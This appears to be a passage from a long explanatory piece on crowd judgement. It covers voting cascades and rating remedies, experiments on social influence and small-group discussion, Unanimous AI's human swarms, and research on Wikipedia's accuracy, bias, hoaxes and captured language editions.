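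So many people agreed that there seemed to be more evidence than there was. Nearly all of them relied on one resemblance and one rumour, as in a cascade where a thousand choices rest on the first two tips. The earlier search through the photographs had a different flaw. If the pictures showed 3,000 people and one in fifty had a suitable bag and an odd expression, there would be 60 innocent suspects for two bombers. Votes could select the most suspicious-looking of them but could not add evidence of guilt. The forum's users also had no quick way to find out that they were wrong, whereas a programmer who copies a bad answer from Stack Overflow may see it fail.

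### Remedies

Sites can hide the score until people have voted. Since 2013 Reddit has let moderators conceal the scores of new comments for a set period to reduce bandwagon voting. Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman compared a platform that showed people earlier ratings before they voted with one that showed them only afterwards. Opinions followed regular patterns on the platform that showed ratings afterwards, but became either neutral or increasingly extreme on the one that showed them beforehand. The platforms may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

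*When Sheep Shop* recommends hiding an item's ratings until it has ten, which would make those ten independent. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, an average of ten is typically off by about 0.3 stars, so it would give later raters a much better starting point than one person's rating. But hiding the ratings does not help much if the site still sorts items by them.

Random ordering directly addresses the effect of a post's position on its ratings. According to Glenski and Weninger, Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg tried several ways of ordering posts and found that random order produced the least biased ratings. When they ranked posts by popularity, small early differences led to inconsistent results. However, random order also made people look through a lot of dull material. A site could use it only for new items, which a bad start harms most.

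Another option is to leave the order alone and correct the votes for position. Suppose the top answer on a page normally gets 50 per cent of the votes and the third answer 15 per cent, whatever their quality. A third-placed answer with 25 per cent has then done better for its position than a top answer with 50 per cent, and should move up. When *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* adjusted for position in a similar way, the same answers came out as popular regardless of how many were visible, which suggests that the adjusted votes reflected quality.

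Sites can adjust star ratings for how strict each reviewer is. An article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership reports that a platform's top 1,000 users liked much the same films as everyone else but rated nearly all of them lower. A site that highlights its most experienced reviewers can therefore make good films look worse. Measuring each rating against the reviewer's own average fixes this, and also reduces the effect of accounts that give everything five stars.

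A simpler adjustment accounts for small numbers of reviews, which shoppers tend to overlook. For example, the site could add ten imaginary ratings to every product, each equal to the site's overall average of 4.0. A product with three five-star reviews would then score 4.2 instead of 5, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.6 would still score nearly 4.6. A seller would have to buy many more fake reviews to reach the top.

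## Discussion, networks and real-time human swarms

Early votes can distort later ones, yet the Good Judgment Project's teams forecast better than people working alone. Both involve social influence, a change in a person's judgement caused by seeing other people's judgements. Researchers isolate its effect by asking a factual question, collecting private answers, showing people what others said and asking again.

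### Students who saw each other's estimates

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and seated them in 12 groups of 12, each in a separate cubicle. The students in each group answered six questions about Swiss geography, immigration and crime, giving five estimates for each. For two of the questions the students learned nothing about each other's estimates, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates. An estimate within 10 per cent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs and a less accurate one earned 0.70, 0.35 or nothing, so students earned nothing for conforming in itself.

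Many students misjudged the order of magnitude when estimating the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The country recorded 198, but the mean of the first estimates was 838. The geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used logarithms to measure the crowd's error.

Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates but barely changed the crowd's error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's range. To measure this, the researchers counted the estimates on each side of the truth and took the smaller number. If three of the 12 students guessed too low and nine too high, the measure was three, and its maximum was six. Social influence lowered it by about one. Students also became more confident than when they answered five times without seeing others' answers.

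Lorenz and colleagues conclude that even mild social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds, but their data support a weaker claim. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance of the estimates falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. Simon Farrell reanalysed the data later in 2011 and confirmed that it had. Seeing each other's answers made the students more accurate, so some of their extra confidence was justified. Someone who wanted only the crowd's estimate would have gained almost nothing and might have mistaken the agreement for accuracy.

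Other experiments are more favourable to sharing answers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the Zurich result surprising, because an earlier study had found that giving people statistics or arguments as feedback improved accuracy. Granovskiy et al. (2015) found a significant but small improvement on questions with percentage answers, such as how many Americans are left-handed. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found comparable gains whether people saw every answer or only the average.

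### Networks with and without a centre

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a much larger experiment in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal, the sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Most participants belonged to networks of 40 and earned money for accuracy. They answered once alone, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. Everyone had the same number of connections in the 13 decentralised networks, while one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else in each of the 13 centralised ones. The remaining 320 participants revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

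In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent, as it had in Zurich, but this time the crowd became more accurate. The error of the mean fell by 10 per cent, the error of the median by 12 per cent and the average individual error by 23 per cent. People who revised alone reduced their own errors by only 3 per cent, and their group's mean and median did not improve significantly.

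The centralised networks did not reliably become more or less accurate overall, because the result depended on the person at the centre. The error of the mean fell by 43 per cent when that person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away from it. The spread of estimates shrank by about as much as in the decentralised networks, so convergence did not indicate whether a group was becoming more accurate.

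The decentralised crowds improved because people with accurate first estimates revised them less. This was partly because their estimates were already close to their neighbours' average, which gave them less reason to change. The pattern was weaker but still present after the researchers allowed for that distance (a correlation of 0.25 between initial error and the size of the revision). The pattern was also stronger in the groups whose mean estimates improved most.

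Exchanging estimates improves individuals' accuracy more reliably than the crowd's. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals again became more accurate, but the group's average did not measurably improve. He and his co-authors also argue that the Zurich study had too few groups to detect an improvement of the size they found. This is plausible, because the Zurich study had only 12 groups, and Becker's groups were more than three times as large.

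### The same four people, right and wrong

Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, estimate 100, 120, 130 and 150. Their mean estimate is 125. Each then sees some of the other estimates and may revise once.

| What happens | Revised estimates | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| All move halfway to the group mean | 112.5, 122.5, 127.5, 137.5 | 125 |
| Ana does not move; the others move halfway | 100, 122.5, 127.5, 137.5 | 121.9 |
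| Dev does not move; the others move halfway | 112.5, 122.5, 127.5, 150 | 128.1 |
| Ana is central | 116.7, 110, 115, 125 | 116.7 |
| Dev is central | 125, 135, 140, 133.3 | 133.3 |

In the last two rows, the central person sees the average of the other three people's answers, the other three see only the central person's answer, and everyone moves their own answer halfway towards what they see.

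If everyone is equally willing to move and equally visible, the mean doesn't change. The group improves if Ana holds firm and gets worse if Dev does. The standard deviation falls from 18.0 to 13.7 in both cases, so an observer who didn't know the answer couldn't tell from the spread whether the group had improved. If the others keep averaging over more rounds, everyone ends up at 100 if Ana never moves, or at 150 if Dev never moves.

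Most of the apparent conflict between the experiments arises because influence helps when accurate people change their answers less and nobody is too central, but does harm when the confident or central people are wrong. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves more generally that the best result comes when each person's influence is exactly proportional to their accuracy.

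A decentralised network is not always better, however. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, describes centralisation as the key network property for crowd estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four data sets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The Zurich data suggest why, since the arithmetic mean there was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3 per cent of cases. A group that converged on one randomly chosen student's estimate would therefore usually have done better than one that converged on its mean.

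### Confident mistakes and partisan groups

Some questions tend to make people confident in a wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments with questions of this type, which suggest a single compelling wrong answer. Participants influenced each other substantially even though they could have worked out the answer by logic, and groups easily went wrong. Those who first said they were unsure learned more than those who confidently gave the wrong answer, so a site that lists only answers hides useful information about who is unsure.

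Political questions could cause the same problem if the most biased members of a party are also the least willing to revise their answers, because they would pull everyone else towards them, as Dev did. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes how Becker, Ethan Porter and Centola modelled this possibility before testing it in 2019. They put people into groups of only Republicans or only Democrats and asked factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama.

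Individual beliefs became 35 per cent more accurate after people saw their group's answers, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). Each party's beliefs also moved closer to the other's, although the parties had no contact. The 35 per cent figure alone does not show that the crowd's estimate improved, because convergence within a group makes its members more accurate on average even if the group's mean does not change. The result is still evidence against the fear that like-minded groups inevitably make each other's factual beliefs worse.

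But participants in Becker's study earned money for accuracy and exchanged numerical estimates, whereas a partisan forum rewards posts that please or enrage its members. Becker cautioned that a group motivated to stir up controversy might behave differently.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a crowd's estimate by taking account of how strongly each person resists influence. A site could collect an estimate from each user, show them the others' answers, collect a second estimate and give more weight to those who barely changed their answers. This should work where resistance reflects knowledge, but on the bat-and-ball question it could give more weight to people who are confident but wrong.

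### Small groups that talk

A person who sees an outlying estimate without the reasons for it cannot tell whether it comes from an expert or a typing error. Discussion can supply those reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested the effect of discussion on a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. Audience members first answered general-knowledge questions alone, including one about the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some then formed 280 groups of five, discussed some of the questions for a minute each and tried to agree on an answer. Finally, everyone answered alone again.

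Averaging all 5,180 first answers reduced error by 52 per cent compared with individual estimates. Averaging the groups' agreed answers reduced the remaining error by about 49 per cent. Combining the answers of four groups (20 people) was more accurate than averaging thousands of separate answers.

A group of five can ignore an absurd guess that would distort a mean, which might explain some of the improvement, but reasoning probably explains more. In a follow-up with 100 students, 20 groups rated how much each of six procedures had helped them agree. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, also describes this follow-up. According to a commentary published by WBGO (2018), an American radio station, the groups most often reported that they had shared arguments and reasoned together, rather than deferring to the most confident or stubborn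 member, and answers to questions they had not discussed did not improve.

The groups also had no contact with each other, so one group's bad argument could not spread to the other 279, and averaging across groups could still cancel many of their errors. An open discussion thread with 1,400 participants would lack that protection, and its first few comments could start an information cascade.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues list three further studies, all with human participants, that replicated the advantage of averaging small groups' answers. Some of the original researchers also moved the experiment into online chatrooms, where they could record what people wrote. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, explains that groups did better the more they broke a problem into parts, instead of just comparing and combining their first guesses. For example, if a group is estimating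 how many goals were scored at the 2018 football World Cup, one person might know that there were 64 matches and another might suggest 2.5 goals per match. Multiplying these gives 160, and the true figure was 169. The researchers could teach groups this method quickly, and it improved their estimates. An online community could adopt it by adding a sentence of instructions.

#### Judging a debate

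People can also benefit from arguments they only read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as "mirror life". Two copies of an AI model then argued for opposite statements, and each person chose again.

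Individual accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Reading a debate was more useful than questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which produced no improvement. Among the methods for combining several human judges' answers, weighted voting did best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. People who were less confident at the start gained more from the debate.

These are large gains, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also chose topics and recruited judges so that about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief, which left much to correct. Results were mixed for AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0. Both started far ahead of the human judges and so had less room to improve.

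### Searching for a solution

Sharing answers can also hurt a group that is looking for the best design or plan, because if everyone copies the best solution found so far, nobody explores the alternatives. *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving* (2023) simulated teams whose members searched for good strings of 20 zeros and ones. In the complex version, the value of each digit depended on ten others, so improving one part could spoil another. Teams found better solutions to complex problems when members copied a neighbour only if the neighbour's solution was much better than their own, though these teams also took longer to agree.

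*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that sparse networks, garbled messages and stubbornness often help because they keep a group considering different solutions for longer. It makes exceptions for problems simple enough to solve by trial and error and for teams whose members want different things. Sparse communication is not always best, though. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* points out that a central member is almost certain to see all the critical information.

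### How a human swarm chooses an answer

The engineer Louis Rosenberg founded the company Unanimous AI in 2014 to let people decide together in real time, in a process modelled on honeybees choosing a nest site. Its "human swarms" work as follows:

1. A question appears on everyone's screen at once, with the possible answers arranged around a pointer, or "puck".
2. Each person drags a small magnet to pull the puck towards an answer. They see the puck move, but not the other magnets.
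3. Software continually combines the pulls and moves the puck.
4. People must keep repositioning their magnets as the puck moves, and may switch to another answer at any time.
5. The software infers how strongly people hold their views from whether they stand firm, hesitate or switch, and adjusts their influence accordingly.
6. The group has answered when the puck reaches an option. If it has not done so after about a minute, there is no answer.

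A swarm can therefore reach a different result from a vote. If four of ten people favour answer A, three favour B and three favour C, A wins a plurality vote. In a swarm, B's supporters may see that the puck is not moving towards B and pull towards C, their second choice, which then wins by six to four. This information about second choices could make the group more accurate, but a ranked ballot would also collect it, without participants influencing each other.

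The weighting resembles the proposal to favour people who resist influence, and it has the same weakness, since somebody who never wavers may be stubborn rather than expert. Unanimous AI's papers describe the weighting only in general terms, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce it or test it separately from the moving puck.

#### Football bets and X-rays

In 2016 Rosenberg, David Baltaxe and Niccolo Pescetelli compared a swarm of 29 football fans with a conventional vote by 469 others on 20 bets about that year's Super Bowl. The swarm was right 68 per cent of the time and the vote 47 per cent. Those percentages correspond to 13 and 9 correct answers out of 19, so it seems that one bet did not count and that the swarm led by four. This is thin evidence for a general advantage, because all the bets concerned one match and the two groups contained different people.

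The best-known medical test of a human swarm took place at Stanford, where eight radiologists looked for pneumonia in 50 chest X-rays. In 2018 Rosenberg and colleagues from Stanford and the company reported that the swarm made 33 per cent fewer errors than the radiologists alone. It was also 22 per cent more accurate than CheXNet, a Stanford AI system. A follow-up published in 2019, led by the radiologist Bhavik Patel, used 13 radiologists in two groups. Swarms and AI systems both outperformed individual radiologists, and combining the two worked best.

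Simple votes among radiologists who never communicate also beat individual radiologists, so the swarm's advantage over individuals does not show that swarming helped. The test used only 50 images, so each image accounts for two percentage points of accuracy, and an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of nearly six points. The comparison with AI systems from 2018 is also weak evidence of how a swarm would compare with today's systems.

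Rosenberg, Baltaxe and several of their co-authors on these studies worked for Unanimous AI, which sells the system. The medical research also had university co-authors, but it was still not independent of the company.

A study led by Rutwik Shah at the University of California, San Francisco comes closer to an independent test, though it used the company's platform. Three radiologists, and separately five trainees, graded damage to the meniscus, a cartilage in the knee, on MRI scans. The researchers compared their grades with a reference standard using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The radiologists' swarm scored 0.34 and their majority vote 0.11. The trainees' swarm scored 0.37 and their majority vote 0.07. Comparing a swarm with a majority vote is a better test than comparing it with individuals, and the result favours the swarm. But the majority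 votes were barely better than chance, and the swarms' agreement with the reference was only fair.

### Conversational swarms

A group steering a puck can only choose among options that somebody has already listed. In 2023 Unanimous AI introduced "conversational swarms", which let large groups discuss open questions. The software divides people into chatrooms of about five and places an AI agent in each. The agent summarises the main points of the discussion and passes them to an agent in another room, which presents them there as a participant would. An argument can therefore reach hundreds of people while each person reads only the messages in their own room.

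This arrangement keeps the small groups that worked well in Buenos Aires but no longer isolates them, so both good arguments and persuasive mistakes can reach every room. The agents also select what to pass on, which gives them much of the influence that a central person has in a network. A summary that drops an unpopular but correct point could mislead many rooms at once.

The company also claims that swarms do better than individuals on intelligence tests. In 2024 Rosenberg, Gregg Willcox, Hans Schumann and Ganesh Mani reported that people working alone got 45.6 per cent of the questions right on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Conversational swarms of about 35 people got 80.5 per cent right. The researchers equate this with a gain of 28 IQ points and a place in the 97th percentile.

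Comparing the swarms with the average individual makes the gain look more remarkable than it is. In a random group of 35 people, the best member should on average score at about the 97th percentile (35/36), so the swarms did roughly as well as their best members might have done alone. Discussion may help, because someone who sees the pattern can explain it to the others. But Bachrach and colleagues had already achieved a higher IQ score than a crowd's best member by combining answers that people gave separately.

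In 2025 the company reported that groups of about 24 sports fans had used the system to predict 59 baseball games. Their high-confidence picks were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent expected from the betting odds. Leaving out the less confident picks is reasonable if the researchers fixed the rule beforehand, but it reduces an already small sample. The result would be more convincing if it were repeated over a full season.

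Anita Woolley, who studies the general ability of groups, and another researcher from Carnegie Mellon University co-authored a study in which groups of 75 people brainstormed. Participants preferred the linked rooms to a single large chatroom and thought the rooms brought out better answers. The study measured their impressions, not the quality of the ideas.

The IQ and baseball results still lack independent replication. A convincing replication would randomly assign people to join a conversational swarm, talk in separate chatrooms with no agents, or answer privately. It would give all three groups the same amount of time and apply the best available aggregation rule to each. If the swarm did no better than the separate chatrooms, the benefit would come from talking in small groups, which any forum can arrange without the company's software.

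## Collaborative editing: Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, volunteers edit the article text directly. A sentence stands until someone rewrites or removes it. Coordinating through changes to shared work, known as stigmergy, is only part of the process, because editors also argue with each other under an elaborate set of rules.

### What happens to one claim

Anyone can edit most pages on the English Wikipedia without registering, and the changes appear immediately. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version, so undoing an edit takes a click or two. Programs called bots undo much of the obvious vandalism within seconds, but they don't catch errors that look like ordinary edits. For example, if someone adds that the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev was his parents' fourteenth child and the number is wrong, a person has to notice the mistake, perhaps a volunteer who checks recent changes or an editor who has put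 the article on a personal watchlist.

That editor may ask where the number comes from. A claim that someone could reasonably challenge needs a published, reliable source, and whoever wants to keep the claim must find one. The editor can look for a source, mark the sentence "citation needed", or revert the edit, restoring the earlier version. The first contributor might then put the sentence back with a citation to a popular biography, and someone else might object that a historian counts Mendeleev as the thirteenth child. They should then discuss the disagreement on the article's talk page. Administrators can block anyone who reverts a page more than three times in 24 hours.

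On the talk page, editors are supposed to compare sources instead of opinions. They may not settle the matter with their own research, and they should give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. If good biographies disagree, the article can report both numbers. Editors who are still stuck can invite outsiders to comment. An uninvolved editor then sums up the discussion, judging the arguments by Wikipedia's rules and, in principle, not by counting votes. If people keep fighting over the page, an administrator can protect it. The mildest form of protection blocks edits from unregistered users and from accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. The strictest allows only administrators to edit.

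Averaging the two answers about Mendeleev's birth order would give 13.5, which is impossible. Wikipedia's editors instead choose one answer or report the disagreement, and a single editor with a good source can overrule a hundred without one. This process can therefore remove a shared bias, which averaging cannot. But it works only if somebody notices the error and is persistent enough to correct it.

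A little arithmetic shows what the accuracy of such a system depends on. If a claim stays correct for an average time *G* before someone spoils it, and the error then lasts for an average time *L*, the claim is wrong for this share of the time:

*L* / (*L* + *G*)

If someone introduces an error into a claim once in ten years and others correct it within a month, the claim is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If the correction takes five years, the claim is wrong a third of the time. This share depends only on how often errors are introduced and how long they last, so extra editors help only if they shorten correction times by a larger factor than they increase the frequency of errors.

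Some errors last a long time even when the correction is public. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined 845 problematic citations of retracted scientific papers. Editors had removed 54.9 per cent and added a note about the retraction to another 12.2 per cent, but 32.9 per cent were still uncorrected.

Some experimental evidence suggests that several ordinary reviewers can improve a text as much as an expert can. In *Peer-Based Computer-Supported Knowledge Refinement*, Cho, Chung and colleagues (2008) had 28 students write reports and revise them after reading comments from an expert, one fellow student or six fellow students. Students with six reviewers improved the organisation of their reports more than either of the other groups did, and improved originality more than the expert's group did. The three groups did equally well on logic. Six reviewers also give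 more feedback than one, so the result supports using many reviewers but is weak evidence about the value of expertise.

### Nature's comparison with Britannica

In December 2005 the science journal Nature published the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy. Its news staff took entries on 50 scientific topics from the websites of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica, and sent each pair to an expert without revealing which entry was which. They received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. They also found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, which is about four per Wikipedia entry and three per Britannica entry.

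The two entries on Mendeleev were the worst pair. The historian Michael Gordin found 19 errors in Wikipedia's and eight in Britannica's. One error was calling Mendeleev the fourteenth child when he was the thirteenth.

Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction. *Fatally Flawed* (2006), its response, objected that a third more errors is not "close", as Nature's summary had said, and that many of the alleged errors were matters of opinion. One reviewer had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, so some of the "omissions" were in the part Nature had left out. The entry on the aldol reaction combined passages from two articles with a linking phrase Britannica had not written. Other texts came from Britannica's yearbooks or student encyclopedia. Nature had also not checked its reviewers' claims, and at least one, about the spelling of the Italian town of Crotone,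 was apparently wrong.

Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. It replied that it had compared the content of the two websites, using excerpts from both, and was confident that all the Britannica material it sent reviewers came from Britannica's website. Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. Because the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were criticising, Nature saw no reason why mistakes in their unchecked claims should have favoured either one.

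That last argument holds for the difference between the two totals but not for their ratio. If reviewers had wrongly counted 40 errors in each encyclopedia, the true totals would be 122 and 83, still 39 apart, but Wikipedia would have 47 per cent more errors than Britannica instead of 32 per cent more. Britannica's complaint about excerpts is also stronger than Nature allowed, because cutting is unfair to whichever encyclopedia loses more text. Even on Nature's own count, Britannica was somewhat more accurate, though it was surprising that an encyclopedia anyone could edit came so close. The comparison did not measure how quickly each could be updated, which was Wikipedia's main advantage.

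### Later evidence, by subject and language

Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*, report that larger versions of *Nature*'s 2005 test suggest Wikipedia now typically surpasses general encyclopedias. They also conclude that its content is of high quality but covers many topics superficially.

Wikipedia's information on drugs is also more accurate than it is complete. In 2014 Jona Kräenbring and co-workers compared its information on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. It agreed with the textbooks 99.7 per cent of the time but contained only 83.8 per cent of the information they gave, so a student relying on it could miss something important.

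Errors also appear as contradictions between articles. François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, as one page correctly states, but a table elsewhere dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from the English edition, used an AI system to look for conflicting statements, and checked its findings by hand. They confirmed 23 contradictions, or 3.3 per cent of the facts, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 5.0 per cent.

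This figure is a minimum for contradictions, because the system will have missed some. It is not an error rate, since one of two conflicting statements may be right and an error that appears only once contradicts nothing. It is still useful for comparing subjects. History had the highest rate of contradictions, followed by everyday life and the social sciences, while mathematics and technology had much lower rates. More than half the contradictions in a larger collection were numerical, and 42 per cent of those were out by one, often in a date. Such slips are easy to make when many editors each handle a separate page and nobody has to check that the pages agree.

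Results for English do not carry over to the other editions, many of which have far fewer editors. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles for signs that a bot or a translation tool had produced them. It flagged 41.5 per cent of the Swahili articles, 15 per cent of the Hindi ones and no more than 7 per cent in most European languages. A translated article may be accurate, but a small community has fewer people to notice errors. In an extreme case, a program written by Sverker Johansson, a Swede, created most of the Wikipedia articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

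### What makes an article good

In 2008 Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University found that adding editors to a Wikipedia article improved it only when they coordinated their work, and made it worse when they did not. They measured quality by following changes in the ratings that Wikipedians give to articles. They distinguished planning on the talk page from coordination in which a few people do most of the writing and the rest fit their edits around it. When an article had many editors, concentrating the work in this way helped, but discussion did not. Both kinds of coordination were most useful early on, when the article still lacked a structure.

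Collaborative editing differs from averaging, where a hundred equal contributions are ideal if their errors are independent. An article needs a consistent order, level of detail and tone, which a hundred people who each contribute a sentence will not supply.

Articles can also benefit from editors who disagree politically. In 2019 Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and co-workers estimated editors' political leanings from how much they had contributed to conservative and liberal topics, then compared the teams behind different articles. Balanced teams of committed partisans produced better articles than one-sided teams or teams of moderates. The effect was clearest in articles on politics, but also appeared in those on social issues and science. The partisans debated longer on the talk pages and appealed to Wikipedia's rules more often.

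The difference probably arises because each side checks what the other would let pass, and the rules give them a way to settle arguments. But editors choose their articles, so part of the difference may come from the kind of topic that attracts both sides. Moreover, the quality scores were a computer's estimates of the ratings Wikipedians would give. These estimates depend heavily on features such as length and references, so a well-referenced article can score highly and still be wrong.

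Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured political slant by looking for phrases that one party in Congress uses more than the other. They compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and Britannica. The Wikipedia articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more biased overall, partly because they were longer, with more room for loaded phrases. The gap shrank with more revisions and was negligible for heavily revised articles.

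In an earlier study of about 28,000 articles, Greenstein and Zhu found that most kept roughly the slant they started with. Wikipedia as a whole became more balanced mainly because people added new articles that leaned the other way. Later work with Grace Gu found that strongly partisan editors tended to contribute less over time. Their withdrawal accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the move towards moderate content, and changes in what individual editors wrote accounted for the rest. Articles that few people revise benefit little from this shift.

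### How much of a crowd is it?

Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales used to tell audiences that a small community wrote most of the encyclopedia. By his count in the mid-2000s, 0.7 per cent of users, or 524 people, had made more than half of the edits, and the most active 2 per cent had made nearly three-quarters.

The programmer Aaron Swartz rightly objected in 2006 that counting edits gives a corrected comma the same weight as a new paragraph. In a tiny sample of articles, he instead measured how much of the surviving text each person had added. He found that most of it came from occasional contributors, many of whom had made only a few edits in total, while the regulars mostly tidied up.

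In 2007, Reid Priedhorsky and co-workers at the University of Minnesota measured who wrote the text that Wikipedia's readers saw. They credited each word to its author every time somebody viewed a page that contained it, so text counted for more if it lasted and was widely read. By this measure, the 10 per cent of editors with the most edits had supplied 86 per cent of what readers saw, and the top 0.1 per cent had supplied 44 per cent. Occasional contributors may still have started many of the articles.

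Wikipedia therefore resembles a fairly small group of committed editors working alongside a very large crowd that supplies facts, spots mistakes and occasionally causes problems. Kittur and Kraut's results suggest that this concentration is part of the reason Wikipedia works. It also means that the total number of people who have ever edited, which is in the millions, is a very poor guide to how many independent judgements support a given sentence. Often a sentence reflects one person's reading of one source, which nobody else has challenged.

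The committed minority of editors is also not representative of readers. Hill and Shaw describe a 2008 survey in which more than 80 per cent of editors were men. The survey relied on volunteers, but better samples since then have not overturned the finding that most editors are men.

### Missing articles, hoaxes and captured editions

Editors can correct only what is already on Wikipedia. Research that Hill and Shaw review found that women and people of colour were less likely to have an article than white men of similar standing. The physicist Donna Strickland had no article when she won a Nobel Prize in October 2018. A volunteer reviewer had declined a draft that May because it lacked enough independent published sources about her. The reviewer was applying the rules more or less correctly, but requiring published sources excludes people whom journalists and biographers have overlooked.

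Hoaxes can survive on Wikipedia because its rules require sources but don't require anyone to read them. In 2016 Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec studied more than 20,000 hoax articles. Editors had flagged about 90 per cent of them within an hour of the first routine check, but about one in a hundred survived for more than a year. People who saw a hoax next to a genuine article picked out the hoax only 66 per cent of the time. A computer program did so 86 per cent of the time, using clues that readers rarely look at, such as the author's editing history and whether other articles mentioned the subject.

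From 2007 to the end of 2012, Wikipedia had an article on the "Bicholim conflict", a supposed war of 1640–41 between the Portuguese in Goa and the Maratha Empire. The article was long and had many references, and a reviewer had given it "Good Article" status. The criteria for that status, which *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) uses to test AI research agents, include inline citations to reliable sources, broad coverage and neutrality. The article seemed to meet them until another editor looked for the cited books and found that key ones did not exist.

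False claims inside genuine articles can do more harm because they may hurt real people. In 2005 an anonymous contributor wrote that the journalist John Seigenthaler, a former assistant to Robert Kennedy, may have been involved in Kennedy's assassination. The claim stayed up for about four months.

In a small edition, the people who enforce the rules may themselves distort articles. From about 2011 to 2020, a group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and blocked editors who opposed them. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, including those at the Jasenovac concentration camp. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published a report that confirmed the takeover. According to the report, speakers of closely related languages also had separate Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian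 editions. People who would have disputed the nationalist version could easily move to another edition, so the Croatian one lost the mixture of opponents that Shi and co-workers found useful.

Hill and Shaw's research contradicts the idea that Wikipedia's way of organising prevents hierarchies or stops early leaders from entrenching themselves. A language edition can also go wrong without hostile leaders. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had created more than 20,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia, written mostly in English with Scottish-looking spellings. The teenager meant well, and for years too few Scots speakers were involved to object.

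### "Digital Maoism"

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made the best-known argument against this approach in a May 2006 essay, "Digital Maoism". Lanier began with his own Wikipedia entry, which called him a film director because he had made one experimental short film. Whenever someone corrected the entry, the description came back within a day.

Lanier's main complaint, though, was that people had begun to treat the collective as an authority, a wise being with something to say, which devalued the individuals who had done the thinking. A text without an author hides the personality and context that help readers judge it. Anonymous editors can manipulate it without bearing responsibility, and a single standard summary can crowd out the more distinctive websites it draws on.

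Lanier accepted that crowds can be wise. He thought they did best when they did not set their own questions, when a simple result such as a single number could show how good the answer was, and when individuals controlled the quality of the information the crowd received. Guessing the weight of an ox fits this description well, unlike writing a biography.

Several people who replied on the website that published the essay said that he had misdescribed Wikipedia. The writer Clay Shirky argued that it was a community with many ways to control proposed changes, not a hive mind. Wales denied that he or any prominent Wikipedian believed in the wisdom of collectives as such. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who had studied the site's editing histories, pointed to the individual voices on its talk pages. The novelist Cory Doctorow advised readers to check the talk pages and editing histories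 to see what was in dispute.

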